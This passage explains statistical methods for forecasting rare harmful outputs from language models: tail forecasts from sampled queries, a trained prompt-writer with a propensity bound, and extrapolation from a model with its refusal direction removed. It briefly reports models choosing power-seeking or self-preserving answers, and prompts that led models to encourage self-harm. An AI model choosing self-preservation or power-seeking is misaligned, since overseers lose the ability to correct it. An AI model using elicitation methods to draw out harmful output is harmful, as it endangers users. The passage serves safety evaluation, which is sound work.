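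Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-8}$ and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-6}$. The magnitude of the exponent shrinks from 8 to 6, or to three quarters of its previous value. In the forecast, it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| Queries, $n$ | Elicitation probability, $Q(n)$ |
|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-8}$ |
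| 1,000 | $10^{-6}$ |
| 10,000 (forecast) | $10^{-4.5}$, or 0.003% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | $10^{-3.4}$, or 0.04% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | $10^{-2.5}$, or 0.3% |

The same forecast can predict the *aggregate risk*, the chance of at least one failure when each of $n$ queries gets one response. Aggregate risk can be high even if every query has a low elicitation probability. For example, it is 63% for 100,000 queries with an elicitation probability of 0.001% each.

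In the main test, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues measured the probability that four Claude models, two of them without safety training, would give a particular harmful answer. They based their forecasts on 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

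The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by 2.4 orders on average. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. With 900 starting queries and 90,000 to predict, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

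The direction of the errors matters for safety, and the Gumbel-tail method underestimated the highest elicitation probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. When predicting the share of queries that would exceed a given elicitation probability, the Gumbel-tail method was off by a factor of six or seven. The simpler method was off by a factor of 2,000 or more, because a moderate error in the tail of the curve becomes a much larger error in the share of queries beyond it.

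The probability of one exact answer is easy to compute but leaves out other harmful wordings. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each query and checked them for a keyword specific to the substance. Their forecasts had an average error of 17 percentage points and were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. This check is crude, since a response can contain the keyword without giving useful instructions.

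Jones and colleagues also ran a test closer to ordinary use. A model wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and they measured how often each prompt led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Their estimates of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what the model would do in an open-ended task.

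SABER fits a curve to the success probabilities of all requests. This method uses only the ten highest, so its forecast can shift considerably with the choice of sample. It also assumes the larger set of queries comes from the same distribution as the smaller one. If one user in a million writes in a language that is missing from the sample, the ten highest scores contain no information about that language. The tests covered increases of up to about a thousandfold, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but they didn't have the data to check.

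For a found attack, the queries would be variants from a stated perturbation distribution. The forecast would estimate how effective the best of 100,000 variants is likely to be, based on careful measurements of 1,000. For someone worried about a persistent attacker, this is more useful than the average $\theta$. It doesn't provide $I(U)$, because the variants would still come from the tester's rule.

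### A lower bound, with prompts from a trained writer

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, looks for rare behaviours by training a model to write prompts that elicit them. An earlier paper on this approach, *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trains the writer to imitate the distribution of prompts given that the behaviour has occurred. Under that distribution, each prompt's probability is proportional to $I(x)p(x)$, with the writer's estimate of how natural a prompt is in place of $I$. This is also the ideal choice of $D$ for importance sampling, because every prompt would have the same value of $I(x)p(x)/D(x)$ and no single prompt could dominate the estimate. A trained writer only approximates this distribution, so any natural prompt that it samples too rarely can still carry a huge weight.

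Training a writer for a very rare behaviour is difficult because almost every attempt earns zero reward. Transluce's solution, which Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes, is to draw responses from a separate proposal model that shows the behaviour more often. A lower bound called the propensity bound (PRBO) then supplies a smoother reward. The usual way to build such a bound starts from importance sampling over responses. Let $T(y \mid x)$ be the target model's probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $q(y \mid x)$ the proposal model's probability, and $s(y)$ a score between 0 and 1 for how well the response fits the description of the behaviour. Then

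$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim T}[s(y)] = \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{T(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\,s(y)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \frac{T(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + \log s(y)\right].$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. Taking logarithms before averaging keeps a few huge weights from dominating, but it usually makes the estimate too low.

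The shortfall depends on the proposal model. Suppose the target has 1,000 possible harmful responses to a prompt, each with probability $10^{-7}$, for a total of $10^{-4}$. If the proposal model always produces the same one, the bound is $10^{-7}$. If it spreads its responses evenly over all 1,000, the bound is exactly $10^{-4}$. A high bound therefore proves the behaviour is likely on that prompt, but a low bound may only mean that the proposal model is poor.

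The trained writers found ordinary-looking prompts that led a model to encourage self-harm. The tested models were Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, according to Transluce's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* careers page. All of these models have open weights, so testers can calculate the probability of any response. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) names the need for this access as a drawback of the approach.

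Schwettmann also describes preliminary tests in which testers vary features of a discovered prompt in a controlled way and measure how each affects the response. Such a test would help define the neighbourhood of a discovered attack. If the failure depends on the user's apparent mood but not on the exact wording, $U$ includes every prompt with that mood and topic, and $I(U)$ could be many orders of magnitude larger than for a set of near copies.

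The bound applies to responses to a given prompt. Averaging it over the writer's prompts gives a result for prompts written by a model trained to cause trouble, not the public's prompts. Schwettmann acknowledges that these methods don't show how likely the situations are in the real world, and suggests measuring behaviour on real user data where available and using simulated users otherwise. A developer with access to logs could estimate $I(U)$ directly by counting the prompts that have the relevant features.

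### Interpolating from a less safe model

*Logit path extrapolation*, a method from 2026, estimates the compliance rate for a single prompt with the help of a second model on which compliance is common. Its test used Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a version of the same model with the internal direction associated with refusal removed. At each token, the method mixes the two models' *logits*, the scores that determine token probabilities:

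$$\ell_\alpha = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{modified}}.$$

The mixture goes from the modified model at $\alpha = 0$ to the original model at $\alpha = 1$. The tester measures how often the mixture complies at several values of $\alpha$ where compliance is frequent enough to measure. On the test prompts, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line once the rate was below 50%, so the tester can extend the line to $\alpha = 1$. If the rate is 30% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 3% at $\alpha = 0.7$, the forecast for the original model is about 0.1%.

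The test used harmful requests from HarmBench with which the original model never complied in 100 responses. It measured how well each method's estimates separated requests that got at least one compliant response in 100,000 from those that got none. Logit path extrapolation matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses. It also did better than importance sampling with responses from the modified model.

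The 30-fold saving applies to ranking prompts. The measure was the chance that a randomly chosen prompt from the first group gets a higher estimate than one from the second, so a method that made every estimate a hundred times too high would score just as well. The grouping depends on a language-model judge. If the judge randomly misclassified one refusal in 100,000 as compliance, 63% of the prompts that never produced real compliance would be in the first group.

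The straight line was observed for one pair of models, and there is reason to expect it to bend. Suppose a prompt can lead to two kinds of failure that are equally common at $\alpha = 0.5$, but the first becomes rare much faster than the second as $\alpha$ rises. The points where failures are common reflect the steep early decline of the first kind, while the rate at $\alpha = 1$ depends almost entirely on the second, so the forecast will be too low. The worst case is a failure that the modified model seldom shows, because it hardly affects the line.

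The method can also work with a distribution of prompts, because it needs only a success or failure at each $\alpha$. A tester could draw a fresh variant of a found attack for every response and extrapolate to $\theta$. The line would probably bend more, since some variants lose their effect sooner than others. Suppose two equally common variants both succeed 40% of the time at $\alpha = 0.5$, and each increase of 0.1 in $\alpha$ divides one rate by ten and the other by two. A line through the averages at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 predicts a variant success rate of 0.23% for the original model, while the true rate is 0.63%.
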